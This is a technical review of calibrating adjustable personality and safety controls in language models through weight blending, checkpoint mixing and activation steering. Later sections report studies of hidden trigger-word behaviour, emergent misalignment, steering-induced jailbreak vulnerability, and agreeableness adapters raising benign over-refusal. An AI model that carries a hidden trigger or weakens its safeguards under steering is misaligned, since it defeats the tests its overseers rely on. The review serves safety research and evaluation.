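Calibration uses a measured response curve instead of assuming that the trait is proportional to λ:

1. Choose a trait score, and collect prompts that resemble real use and played no part in training.
2. Generate answers at several values of λ and average the scores at each one.
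3. Fit a curve that never falls as λ increases.
4. Read the curve backwards, from the target score to λ.
5. Test that λ on fresh prompts that played no part in the earlier steps.

Isotonic regression is a common way to do the third step. Wherever the measured score drops, it replaces the neighbouring values with their average, and it repeats this until no drops remain.

For example, suppose a developer blends an informal and a formal model and scores every blend on the same 200 prompts. These numbers are invented:

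| λ | Measured formality | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 19 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 31 | 31 |
| 0.4 | 48 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 54 |
| 0.6 | 53 | 54 |
| 0.7 | 54 | 54 |
| 0.8 | 66 | 66 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 81 |
| 1 | 88 | 88 |

If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 points, each average has a standard error of about 1 point. The dip from 55 to 53 could then be noise, so it is reasonable to smooth it away with a monotonic fit. A much larger dip would suggest that the trait really weakens there, and the developer should not smooth it away.

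On this curve, λ = 0.7 gives a score of 54, only 55 percent of the way between the endpoints. Drawing straight lines between the fitted points and reading them backwards gives these coefficients:

| Target score | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.35 |
| 53 | 0.48 |
| 54 | anything from 0.5 to 0.7 |
| 55 | 0.71 |
| 70 | 0.83 |
| 95 | none between 0 and 1 |

The inversion fails at a score of 54, because a fifth of the λ range gives that score. It is also unreliable just above and below 54. Raising the target from 53 to 55 moves λ from 0.48 to 0.71, so an error of a point or two in the curve could shift λ just as far. Within the flat stretch, the developer can choose a λ by another measure, such as perplexity or side effects on other traits. The flat stretch may come from the scoring method, so it is also worth checking whether the text itself has stopped changing.

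Suppose the developer sets λ = 0.83 for a target of 70 and gets an average of 66 on 200 fresh prompts. The curve and the new test each have a standard error of about 1 point, which gives their difference a standard error of about 1.4, so the 4-point shortfall is probably not due to chance. Near this target the curve rises by 1.5 points for each 0.01 of λ, so increasing λ to about 0.85 or 0.86 should correct it. The next test needs another set of prompts, because the second set has now influenced the choice of λ.

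Calibration only controls the average score. With a standard deviation of 15 points and a bell-shaped spread, about a third of the answers would still miss the target by more than 15 points. If the scores have two peaks, there may be no answers that score near the average.

A control also needs limits on how far users can turn it. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) sets these limits for activation steering. The upper limit is the strength that gives the highest trait score while raising perplexity by less than 50 percent and lowering F1, its measure of text quality, by less than 25 percent. The lower limit is the smallest strength that produces a statistically significant change. A larger test can detect a smaller change, so the lower limit depends partly on the size of the test.

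Where the curve is steep, a coarse set of measurements can miss most of the useful range. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports an example in which activation steering changes which software tool a model picks. Eight instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters reached high accuracy between strengths of 0.5 and 1.0. Linear interpolation between the tested points puts the transition at 0.50 to 0.61, but each point is based on only 20 pairs, so its standard error can be as large as 11 percentage points. A developer would need to test more strengths in that region, using more prompts.

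Calibration can also make the controls for several traits comparable. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) does this for diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining a whole passage. The researchers find the lowest strength at which each trait reaches a reference level, then divide each strength by the largest one. If topic needs a strength of 2 and sentiment needs 5, topic gets a multiplier of 0.4 and sentiment gets 1. The two controls then match at the reference level, but they may differ elsewhere if their response curves have different shapes.

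### Fusian: learning which checkpoints to mix

*Fusian* (Chen and Pan, 2026) automated the conversion from a requested percentage to a blend. It used Qwen3-14B and the Myers-Briggs (MBTI) personality scheme, which has four scales, each with two opposite poles: extraversion and introversion, intuition and sensing, feeling and thinking, and perceiving and judging.

For each pole, they fine-tuned an adapter on answers that showed it and saved a copy after every training update. They then gave each copy, or checkpoint, a questionnaire with 50 items for the relevant scale. A prompt told the model that it was a human taking an MBTI test. Each answer ran from 1 to 5, with 2 points for strong agreement with a pole, 1 point for mild agreement and none for a neutral answer. The score was

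trait percentage = 100 × points for the target pole / points for both poles

The percentage rose unevenly during training. The feeling adapter scored 61 percent after 3 updates, 51 percent after 6 and about 96 percent after 38, and first reached 100 percent after 119. Chen and Pan discarded checkpoints from stretches where the score fluctuated too much, then picked ten of the rest with scores spread evenly over the range.

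The final model adds a mixture of these ten adapters' updates to the original weights:

w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂ + … + w₁₀τ₁₀

The mixing weights cannot be negative and add up to 1, so this is interpolation among ten points instead of two. A small neural network, called the policy, takes the requested percentage and produces a probability distribution over the mixing weights. During training, the system drew a mixture from this distribution, loaded it and scored the model's questionnaire answers. The reward for a miss of size d, on a scale from 0 to 1, was

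R = e^(−20d), plus 0.5 if d is below 0.01

A perfect match therefore earned a reward of 1.5, a miss of 5 percentage points earned 0.37 and a miss of 10 points earned 0.14. Reinforcement learning made mixtures with higher rewards more likely. Training ran for 20 rounds of 32 targets each, 640 in total, whereas the hypothetical calibration above needed 11 blends.

Chen and Pan compared Fusian with other ways of reaching a requested percentage. "Nearest checkpoint" uses the single saved adapter whose score is closest to the target. "Scaled personality vector", from Sun and colleagues, multiplies one task vector by a coefficient. The prompting methods, P² and PersonaLLM, describe a persona and add an instruction such as "You are 70% Extraverted". PISF is an earlier method for controlling personality. The table averages the results over the eight poles.

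| Method | Model | Mean absolute error (points out of 100) | Correlation with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusian | Qwen3-14B | 6.79 | 0.88 |
| Nearest checkpoint | Qwen3-14B | 10.18 | 0.69 |
| Scaled personality vector | Qwen3-14B | 11.36 | 0.62 |
| PersonaLLM prompt | gpt-5-mini | 14.97 | 0.35 |
| PISF | Qwen3-14B | 19.08 | −0.02 |
| P² prompt | gpt-5-mini | 22.39 | 0.04 |
| P² prompt | Qwen3-14B | 23.28 | 0.08 |
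| PersonaLLM prompt | Qwen3-14B | 24.46 | 0.17 |

If the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a model that always scored 50 would have an average error of 25 points. By that standard, most of the numerical prompts gave almost no control. All three methods that change weights by a chosen amount did better than every prompt, and Fusian did best.

More than half of Fusian's average advantage over the nearest checkpoint comes from feeling and thinking. It cut the error from 12.87 to 4.95 for feeling, but only from 5.00 to 4.49 for sensing. Fusian's error was highest for intuition, at 11.88. Linear scaling also failed most clearly there. The personality vector's scores had a correlation of −0.15 with the target, compared with 0.84 for feeling and thinking, so asking for more intuition tended to produce slightly less. Calibration could not fix this, because fitting a rising curve to falling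 scores gives a flat line.

According to Chen and Pan, the vector method relies on hand-set coefficients and assumes linearity. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how well a personality vector would perform after calibration, an alternative that takes fewer resources than training a policy.

They also replaced the policy with a straight-line blend of the two checkpoints closest to the target. The error rose from 4.95 to 10.02 and the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.53. The figures for the full system match those for feeling, the pole where Fusian gained most. They conclude that personality depends on the weights in a complex, nonlinear way. Unreliable checkpoint scores could also contribute. Because a checkpoint was saved at every update, most targets within the adapter's range should have a checkpoint with a similar score, yet the nearest checkpoint still missed by 10 points on average.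 That could happen if the scores change when the model takes the questionnaire again, or if some targets lay outside the range. Removing the filter for unstable checkpoints raised the error to 9.21, which also suggests that noise matters.

### What the Fusian score measures

The policy appears to be trained and tested on the same 50-item questionnaire. If so, the error of 6.79 measures how closely it hits a target on questions it was trained on. Its error on new questions could be larger, which the fifth step of calibration is meant to detect.

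The scoring formula also loses information about intensity because it drops neutral answers. A model that gives 48 neutral answers and mildly agrees with the target pole twice scores 100 percent, the same as a model that strongly agrees 50 times. A score of 70 percent could likewise come from strong or mild answers.

The questionnaire measures how the model describes itself, which may differ from how it writes or acts. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that self-reported traits did not consistently predict models' behaviour in tasks. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into matching scenarios and tested 25 models on both. A model's self-reported score for a trait often failed to predict its rank among the models in the scenarios.

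One possible explanation is that human personality categories don't suit language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with a questionnaire about five traits derived from the behaviour of language models. The researchers compared the answers with 2,500 samples of open-ended text, rated by 151 people and three judging models. Verbosity was the only trait that matched. They also warn that judging models can agree with a model's self-description when human raters do not, so a judging model is not always an independent check.

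*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) is less pessimistic and examines when self-reports do predict behaviour. It separates two reasons why they might match. The self-report and the behaviour could both reflect a stable state of the model, or the questionnaire could still be in the conversation and influence what the model does next. Only the first kind of match would help with calibration, because a user's conversation won't begin with a personality test.

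Most of this evidence compares different models. A questionnaire could fail to rank 25 models correctly and still track the changes in one model as λ increases. Fusian's one printed example of ordinary conversation is consistent with this. A user says they feel like a failure after a bad presentation. At 20 percent feeling, the model tells them to analyse what went wrong, and at 80 percent it sends "a big hug". One example can't show that the trait changes evenly between those settings, so a developer who cares about conversation should calibrate on scored conversations.

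### Asking for a number in the prompt

Numerical prompts have some effect on writing style, but less than requested. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B instructions such as "formality: 2/7" and had a judging model rate the results from 1 to 7. Each extra point in the request raised the rating by 0.32 on average, compared with 1 under perfect control. Going from the lowest request to the highest therefore changed the rating by about 1.9 points out of a possible 6.

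They compared this with a method that scales the effect of a phrase as the model writes. The model calculates the probability of each next token with and without a phrase such as "in a formal tone". The phrase's effect is the difference between the two log-probabilities, and the method multiplies it by λ:

log p_λ = log p_without + λ(log p_with − log p_without)

The result then needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, at λ = 1 the model behaves as if the phrase were in the prompt, and values above 1 exaggerate the phrase's effect. This method interpolates between two sets of outputs, or extrapolates beyond them, without changing the weights.

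The average slope rose to 0.61, nearly double that of the numerical prompts. The effect stopped growing at about λ = 3.33, so the researchers limited their slider to values from 0 to 3. The judging model agreed only moderately with human ratings (kappa = 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A judge that responds more to exaggerated style might favour one method, though noise alone would not.

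In one test, 12 people tried to reproduce target texts with either ordinary prompts or an interface that included these sliders. They matched an average of 3.61 out of 4 requested properties with the interface and 3.31 with prompts alone. The interface also had switches, menus and number controls, so the sliders may account for only part of the difference.

A developer can also calibrate prompts by measuring the ratings for requests from 1 to 7 and picking the request that gives the desired score. This calibration can correct uneven steps but cannot widen a range of 1.9 points.

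### Activation steering as an adjustable control

To steer activations, a developer usually builds a vector by subtracting the average activations on text without the trait from those on text with it, then multiplies the vector by a coefficient λ. This requires no fine-tuning, and the developer can change λ at any time. Choosing λ is no easier than choosing the coefficient for blended weights. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* describes current practice as ad hoc and says that too little steering changes nothing, while too much damages the output.

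Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours on Llama-3.1-8B, including personality traits, writing habits and impressions of famous people. They built each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 with strengths from 1 to 20, and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. As the strength increased, the typical trait score rose to a peak and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question dropped throughout.

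On an inverted U, two strengths can give the same score. If the score peaks at λ = 6, a target of 60 might be reachable at both 3 and 11, and the lower strength will usually do less damage. The developer should therefore fit the monotonic curve only up to the peak. If the fit included the falling part, isotonic regression would average it with the peak and hide both.

Bas and Novak also compared steering with prompts that assign the same model a persona. The table gives average trait scores out of 100.

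| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering slightly outscored prompting on personality but did much worse on roles that require specific knowledge. It also reduced quality more, with average relevance of 44.0 compared with about 80 for prompting, and average coherence of 49.3 compared with about 88. If those averages include the strongest settings, they overstate the loss of quality at a well-chosen strength. The ranking of the categories is uncertain because the table is hard to reconcile with a statement elsewhere in the results that personas reached higher peaks than personality traits.

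The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (r = −0.045), so a developer can't use it instead of measuring the response curve. Building the vector from more examples did help in the case shown, a vegan persona, where it allowed stronger steering before quality collapsed.

Hoppe and colleagues found monotonic curves for three personality traits on Llama-3-8B. They excluded every setting that raised perplexity by more than 50 percent, so the curves could still fall at higher strengths. They also describe the relation as linear, which a monotonic rise alone doesn't establish.

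In their main experiment, Hoppe and colleagues combined traits. A vector built on normal activations may point in the wrong direction after another vector has shifted them. The researchers therefore built the vectors in sequence, training each on a mixture of normal activations and activations that earlier vectors had shifted by random amounts. They aimed for high extraversion, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, and GPT-4 scored the model's short self-descriptions from 1 to 5.

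| Method | Extraversion | Neuroticism | Agreeableness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.50 | 2.88 | 4.00 | 9.95 |
| Vectors built separately | 3.62 | 3.10 | 3.61 | 27.16 |
| Vectors built in sequence | 4.20 | 4.10 | 2.62 | 14.54 |

Building the vectors in sequence gave larger changes with less damage, but perplexity still rose by 46 percent, just within the preset limit.

Some steering vectors have the opposite of their intended effect. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tested standard steering vectors on three models and four tasks: sentiment, sycophancy, toxicity and refusal. On every task except sentiment, the vector for at least one model pushed that model's first word in the wrong direction at most layers. They traced this to a few "sharp" directions in activation space, where a small change has a large effect that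 varies from prompt to prompt. These directions accounted for only 1 to 5 percent of a typical vector's squared length.

Removing the 15 sharpest directions improved longer answers in all 25 conditions tested. For one layer of Mistral-7B, the positive sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Reversing the sign of a faulty vector sometimes helped too, but removing the sharp directions usually worked better.

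The results for first words need some care because Azizi and colleagues count steering as reversed whenever the unwanted word is more probable than the wanted one, even if the model already preferred the unwanted word before steering. Even random vectors had "reversal" rates of 60 to 86 percent in most conditions. The results for longer answers are better evidence, because the researchers compared them with the unsteered model's answers. Any calibration should include λ = 0 and a few small values on either side of it, to check that the control works in the expected direction.

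A single constant may also be too simple. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) trains a small component that sets the strength at every layer based on the model's current activations, much as Yang and colleagues chose a blending coefficient for each question. The strength then adapts to the text, but a user's setting no longer corresponds to one fixed λ.

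### A direct comparison of blending and steering

Few researchers have tested blending and steering on the same task. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, note that most work compares steering methods with each other or with prompts. They compare steering with fine-tuning and adapters using qualitative ratings based on earlier papers, and they call these ratings indicative.

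Kunda and colleagues tested this directly with the three habits described earlier (analogies, bullet points and archaic language). They compared ordinary weight blends with five existing steering methods and with steering vectors that they derived from the adapters. The same classifiers scored every method. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed each intended habit, averaged over three models and all combinations of habits.

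| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight blend | 74.2 | 94.3 | 66.1 | 78.2 |
| Best steering derived from adapters | 19.8 | 65.9 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| Best existing steering method (Linear-AcT) | 1.1 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 30.3 |
| Weakest existing steering method (RE-Control) | 0.4 | 32.6 | 5.7 | 12.9 |

Blending was clearly better than steering at producing these habits, especially elaborate analogies. The adapters changed every layer, while each steering method acted on only one, because existing steering methods damage the text when applied at too many layers. This difference may explain some of the gap. Each habit was only on or off, so we can't tell from this test which method is better at half strength. To find out, researchers would need to calibrate both methods for the same target strengths and compare their errors on new prompts.

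### Cost, timing and access

The methods also differ in what a developer needs to prepare and how easily the strength can change:

| Control | Preparation | Cost of a new setting | Change during a conversation | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the prompt | None | A new instruction | Yes | Text only |
| Scaled phrase | None | A new λ, plus extra model runs for every token | Yes | Next-token probabilities |
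| Activation steering | Example texts and a vector | A new λ | Yes, even between tokens | Internal activations |
| Adapter kept separate | One or two training runs | A new λ | Yes | Weights |
| Blend saved as a full model | One or two training runs | Calculating and loading all the weights | Only by switching models | Weights |

All of these methods need calibration for the requested strength to be meaningful. Testing 200 prompts at each of 11 settings takes 2,200 answers before the final check.

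Each saved blend needs as much storage as a full model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes, so ten settings take up 280 gigabytes. Keeping the adapter separate avoids this and lets the user change the strength by changing one number, as in activation steering, though the adapter adds a small amount of computation to every token.

Fusian needs much more preparation because the policy must try hundreds of mixtures. Chen and Pan acknowledge that testing the model at this stage takes a lot of compute. Once the policy is ready, a new setting only requires mixing ten stored adapters.

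To save time, a language model normally stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. If λ changes partway through a conversation, the stored results still come from the old setting, and the developer can either process the conversation again or accept a mixture of the two settings. The earlier replies also remain in the context, and a model that has just written five formal answers may continue in the same style. A response curve measured on single questions may therefore be wrong after a switch, so the calibration prompts should include conversations in which the setting changes.

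The choice of method often depends on how much access a developer has to the model. Steering and blending both require control over the model's internals. Hoppe and colleagues list this as a limitation because companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide that control. A developer who can only send text to such a model has to rely on prompts, unless the company offers its own way to adjust the trait's strength.

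## Adjusting traits that matter for safety

A refusal control that misses its target by a few points may let the model answer dangerous requests, whereas the same error in a formality control makes the prose slightly stiffer. Researchers have used weight arithmetic to shift average scores for refusal, harmful compliance, frustration and unwarranted apology, but safety also depends on rare failures and on conditions that nobody thought to test.

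### Personality adapters in safety tests

The adapters from *Persona Cartography* changed several safety scores as well as the personality traits they targeted. The researchers tested frustration on Gemma-3-27B because Soligo and colleagues had found that this model sounds increasingly frustrated and desperate when it can't solve a problem. They gave it impossible problems in eight-turn conversations, and a judging model scored each reply for frustration. The neuroticism amplifier clearly raised frustration and the suppressor lowered it. Frustration is close to the definition of neuroticism, so this result mainly shows that the adapters keep working in long, difficult conversations.

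*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) used a different set of adapters to test whether reducing a model's frustration also improves its behaviour or only makes its writing calmer. The researchers gave the original model and each adapted model the same conversations, all written by the original model and all containing seven rejections. The original model misbehaved in 64.7 percent of its next replies, and every adapter reduced both misbehaviour and frustration. In one variant, misbehaviour fell by 16.3 percentage points (interval 12.5 to 20.4). The adapters also reduced misbehaviour after neutral conversations, so most of the improvement did not depend on rejection.

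*Persona Cartography* ran its other safety tests on Llama-3.1-8B. Reducing agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests on a benchmark called CoCoNot, even though agreeable people tend to go along with what others ask. The training description of agreeableness included altruism as well as trust and compliance, and altruism apparently mattered more here. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026), by contrast, describes an agreeable model as "always eager to please the person you talk to". An adapter trained on that description might well increase harmful compliance, so a developer can't predict the safety effect from the name of the trait.

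A second benchmark, WildJailbreak, tests whether a model complies with harmful prompts and whether it refuses benign ones. Increasing agreeableness reduced harmful compliance but made the model refuse more benign prompts. Increasing conscientiousness had little effect on either. When the researchers combined the two amplifiers and adjusted their scales, harmful compliance fell with little increase in benign refusals, a better trade-off than any single adapter gave.

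The researchers picked these two traits after testing the adapters one at a time on the same benchmark, so the results may overstate how well the combination works, although they used more prompts for the second comparison. Testing on a new benchmark would show how much of the gain remains.

The researchers also tested whether an adjustment lasts through a 15-turn conversation. A system prompt (a standing instruction given before the conversation) lowered openness at first, but the score drifted back to its original level. The openness adapter and activation capping, which limits how far activations can move in a chosen direction, both kept it low throughout. Each setting had only 20 conversations, and the researchers had not matched the strengths of the three methods, so the test can compare their stability but not their strength.

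### Why these studies need a control adapter

In another test, the researchers counted how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly objected to something it had said. The control adapter had almost as large an effect in this test as the agreeableness amplifier. The control was trained in the same way, but with a description that told the model not to vary on any of the five traits.

Without the control, the whole change would look like an effect of agreeableness. Suppose the original model apologises in 30 percent of cases, the control in 48 percent and the agreeableness amplifier in 50 percent (these numbers are invented). The amplifier's rate is 20 points above the original model's but only 2 points above the control's. Multiplying an adapter by λ scales everything in it, including habits that come from the training method, so the apology rate could rise steadily with λ even if agreeableness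 had almost nothing to do with it.

A random vector of the same length, which Ilharco and colleagues used, is not a substitute, because it contains none of the habits a model picks up from fine-tuning, such as the teacher's phrasing or a typical answer length. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) includes a reviewer's objection on these grounds to a study of personas in weight space that had compared its directions with random ones. The reviewer also wanted a comparison with a model fine-tuned on general instruction data.

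Aneja, Mittal and colleagues note in *Intrinsic Guardrails* that fine-tuning on narrow, benign data sometimes leads to broadly harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If this happened to a personality adapter, an experimenter without a control could easily attribute the harm to the personality trait.

The control in *Persona Cartography* is not perfectly neutral. The paper suggests that an instruction not to vary on five traits probably changes how the model responds. Subtracting the control's effect also assumes that effects are additive. Using two controls, one with the neutral description and one trained on ordinary instructions, would show how much the result depends on the choice of baseline.

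### Subtracting harmful behaviour from chat models

Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Arithmetic*, tried to make models safer by combining subtraction with activation steering:

1. Fine-tune a copy of a chat model on harmful questions and answers, and calculate its task vector, the harm vector.
2. Keep the 10 percent of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
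3. Subtract a multiple of this pruned vector from the model that needs to be safer.
4. Build a steering vector from about 30 harmful questions, each with a safe and a harmful answer, and add it to the activations at every layer.

They tested two chat models and three models fine-tuned for mathematics or code. GPT-4 judged whether each answer to a harmful question was unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged over five sets of questions.

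| Model | Original | Whole vector subtracted | Pruned vector subtracted | Steering only | Pruned vector and steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 chat | 25.3 | 25.9 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 7.0 |
| Mistral instruct | 53.1 | 55.1 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 30.3 |
| WizardMath | 71.7 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 73.3 | 33.5 |
| LlamaMath | 47.3 | 31.4 | 21.1 | 37.2 | 14.9 |
| EvolCodeAlpaca | 77.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 74.4 | 47.4 |

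The full method reduced unsafe answers on every model, though nearly half of the coding model's answers were still unsafe. Subtracting the whole harm vector reduced unsafe answers on the three specialised models but slightly increased them in nine out of ten tests on the chat models. Most of those increases were about 2 points or less, so the safest conclusion is that subtracting the whole vector didn't help the chat models. A developer who had tested it only on WizardMath would have expected a large improvement.

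The effects of the method's two parts were not additive either. On WizardMath, the pruned vector alone reduced unsafe answers by 20.3 points and steering alone increased them by 1.5, so the two effects would add up to a reduction of 18.8 points. The combined method reduced unsafe answers by 38.2 points. One possible reason is that Hazra and colleagues calculate the steering vector after editing the weights, so the combined method uses a different steering vector from the one tested alone.

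Unlike the agreeableness adapter, the full method did not generally make models refuse more harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that can look dangerous, Llama-2's refusal rate fell from 17.8 to 8.7 percent. Mistral's rose from 5.2 to 5.7 percent, a difference of one question if the test had 230 questions, as the percentages suggest. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly, from 46.9 to 45.6 percent for Llama-2 and from 62.0 to 60.1 percent for Mistral.

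Hazra and colleagues did not search for the best settings, so their main results show little about how safety changes with λ. One of the five question sets is a weak test because it also supplied the examples for both vectors, but results improved on the other four too. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, and all are now old.

Harmful traits may also respond to blending differently from harmless ones. *PERSONA* (2026), which scales and adds activation vectors for the Big Five traits, reports that a model's safety training resisted directly harmful traits but did not stop some risky ones. If weight blends behave similarly, a response curve for extraversion would not reliably predict the curve for malice.

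### Scaling task vectors and fairness between groups

In *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025) used Llama-2-7B to detect hate speech in 6,898 short posts, each labelled with a gender or racial group. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group's posts, then added all the task vectors with the same coefficient, λ, which they tested from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

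They used two measures of unfairness. Demographic parity difference (DPD) compares how often the classifier flags posts from different groups. If it flags 30 percent of one group's posts and 20 percent of another's, the DPD is 0.10. Equalised odds difference (EOD) compares the groups' error rates, separately for hateful and non-hateful posts.

On the gender data, accuracy peaked at about λ = 0.2, but both measures of unfairness were relatively high there. Above λ = 0.3, unfairness fell steadily while accuracy stayed competitive with ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who chose λ by accuracy alone would therefore have picked one of the less fair settings. Accuracy on the training data was highest at λ = 0.8, so the choice also depends on which data the developer uses to measure accuracy.

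At the coefficients with the best training accuracy, task arithmetic was fairer than ordinary fine-tuning for five of the seven gender groups but only three of the eight racial groups. The researchers also tried adding one group's vector to a model fine-tuned on everyone's posts. As they added more of the vector for men, average accuracy rose slightly and both unfairness measures fell at every step. But accuracy for women remained lower, and fairness for women didn't improve consistently. Adding the vector for Native Americans left accuracy stable and increased average unfairness. An average can therefore improve smoothly while some groups gain nothing or do worse, just as a trait can strengthen on average across prompts while weakening on some of them.

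To explain the curves, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues derive an upper limit on DPD:

DPD ≤ 2L Σ |λ_g − 1| ‖τ_g‖

L caps how quickly the classifier's score can change as the weights move, and τ_g and λ_g are the task vector and coefficient for group g. The upper bound on the gap shrinks to zero when every coefficient is 1, because the proof assumes that the balanced model treats all groups equally. But the actual gap can rise while the bound falls. The proof also requires the coefficients to add up to the number of groups. Equal coefficients meet this requirement only at λ = 1, so the result does not strictly apply to the rest of the measured curve.

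The researchers found similar trade-offs with smaller language models on online comments and with an image model that classified faces by age. All of these tasks have a yes-or-no answer, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot's treatment of different users. Some groups were also very small, including one gender category with only 59 posts in the whole data set. Even if all 59 served as test data and the model got 80 percent right, the standard error of its accuracy would be about 5 percentage points.

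### What tests at some settings show about others

Suppose a developer tests a blend on 300 harmful prompts and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 percent when p is 0.0099, so a failure rate of up to about 1 percent is consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests could produce nearly 10,000 failures. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

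The limit assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 prompts with ten answers each, and failure depends entirely on the prompt, the test amounts to only 30 independent trials and the limit rises to 9.5 percent. The limit also applies to only one value of λ at a time. A developer who runs 300 trials without a failure at each of 11 settings, and wants 95 percent confidence that all 11 limits hold together, has to raise each limit to about 1.8 percent.

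None of this covers the settings in between, where the curve can be as steep as the one Lan and colleagues measured between λ = 0.60 and 0.63.

A blend can be unsafe even when both endpoints are safe. Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request by refusing, suggesting a safe alternative or giving a harmful answer, with logits of 8 − 16λ, −8 + 16λ and 0, respectively. All three logits are linear in λ, and the one for the harmful answer is constant.

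| λ | Refusal | Safe alternative | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 0.00% | 0.03% |
| 0.25 | 98.2% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.03% | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 99.97% | 0.03% |

In this invented example, both endpoints would pass a 300-prompt test without a failure about 82 percent of the time, yet the middle blend gives a harmful answer to a third of requests. Wu and colleagues measured a milder version of this pattern. Their instruct and thinking models both followed precise instructions much more reliably than the blend at λ = 0.5. None of the safety studies above tested for such a peak in harmful answers, so how often it happens is unknown.

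Test results can also go out of date when something else changes the weights. Hazra and colleagues edited Llama-2 to insert single, harmless facts, and unsafe answers on one set of questions rose from 19.8 to 25.2 percent. Personality adapters may be less fragile, since those in *Persona Cartography* still worked on a blend only a quarter of the way from the pretrained Llama model to its instruction-tuned version. However, the fact that a trait survives a change in the model is weak evidence that its safety effects survive too.

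### Rare and hidden behaviour

Changing λ can lower a trait's average score without making rare, extreme replies less common. Suppose a judge rates frustration from 0 to 10, and one reply in 1,000 scores 10 when it would otherwise score 4. Such replies add only 0.006 to the average, so it could fall by a full point even if they stayed just as common. Counting them directly takes many samples. A developer needs about 4,700 answers at each of two λ settings to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in a failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

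Some behaviour doesn't appear in ordinary tests. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) studies a model that learned to associate an invented word with unsafe behaviour. On the TRAIT questionnaire, the model normally scored low for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. When the word was in its system prompt, all three scores rose to near the top of the scale, while its scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness fell.

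If a developer built a contrast vector from this model's ordinary answers, the examples would contain almost no sign of the hidden traits. Subtracting the vector might weaken those traits by chance or leave them untouched, and tests without the trigger word couldn't show which had happened. This is an inference from how the vectors work, since training does not target behaviour that its examples never show. The questionnaire results don't test it, because they compare the same weights with and without the trigger word and involve no subtraction.

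Safety tests of one control method may also miss the weaknesses of another. In *Persona Non Grata*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) judged 5,568 combinations of personas and test conditions on four models. When they set the personas with system prompts, the order from safest to most dangerous was similar across models, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. Those rankings did not predict which models were vulnerable to activation steering, and Llama-3.1-8B was much more vulnerable to it. Weight blends probably need their own tests for the same reason.

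Inspecting the weights could reveal some traits that the outputs don't. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a "weight lens" for adapters in the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. For each word in a list, the lens finds the direction that represents it in the original model and measures how much of the adapter's update lies along that direction. In tests on 30 adapted models with six traits, the correct trait ranked at or near the top of 12,688 English words, even for traits that did not show up in the generated images. The lens can only find traits on its list, though, and a rule such as "act differently after this word" may not correspond to any single word or phrase.

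### The advantages of an adjustable coefficient

Other ways of changing a model's behaviour have many of the same gaps. Retraining also produces a model with untested rare failures, and each attempt takes another training run. With a stored adapter, a developer can test 21 values of λ on 300 prompts each by generating 6,300 answers without further training. A grid this fine would reveal the peak in the invented example, though it could miss a much narrower one.

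If a problem appears after release, the developer can also restore the original model exactly by setting λ to 0, as long as they have kept the adapter separate. This doesn't undo what the model has already said or done, so it helps most when someone is watching for problems.

Developers can learn more from a set of tests by predicting some of the results first. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* trains models to stay safe under four personality traits and holds back a fifth trait to test whether the safety carries over. A developer could similarly fit a curve to the failure rates at some settings of λ, predict the rates at others, and then measure them. Accurate predictions would justify more confidence about nearby settings, at least for failures common enough to measure.

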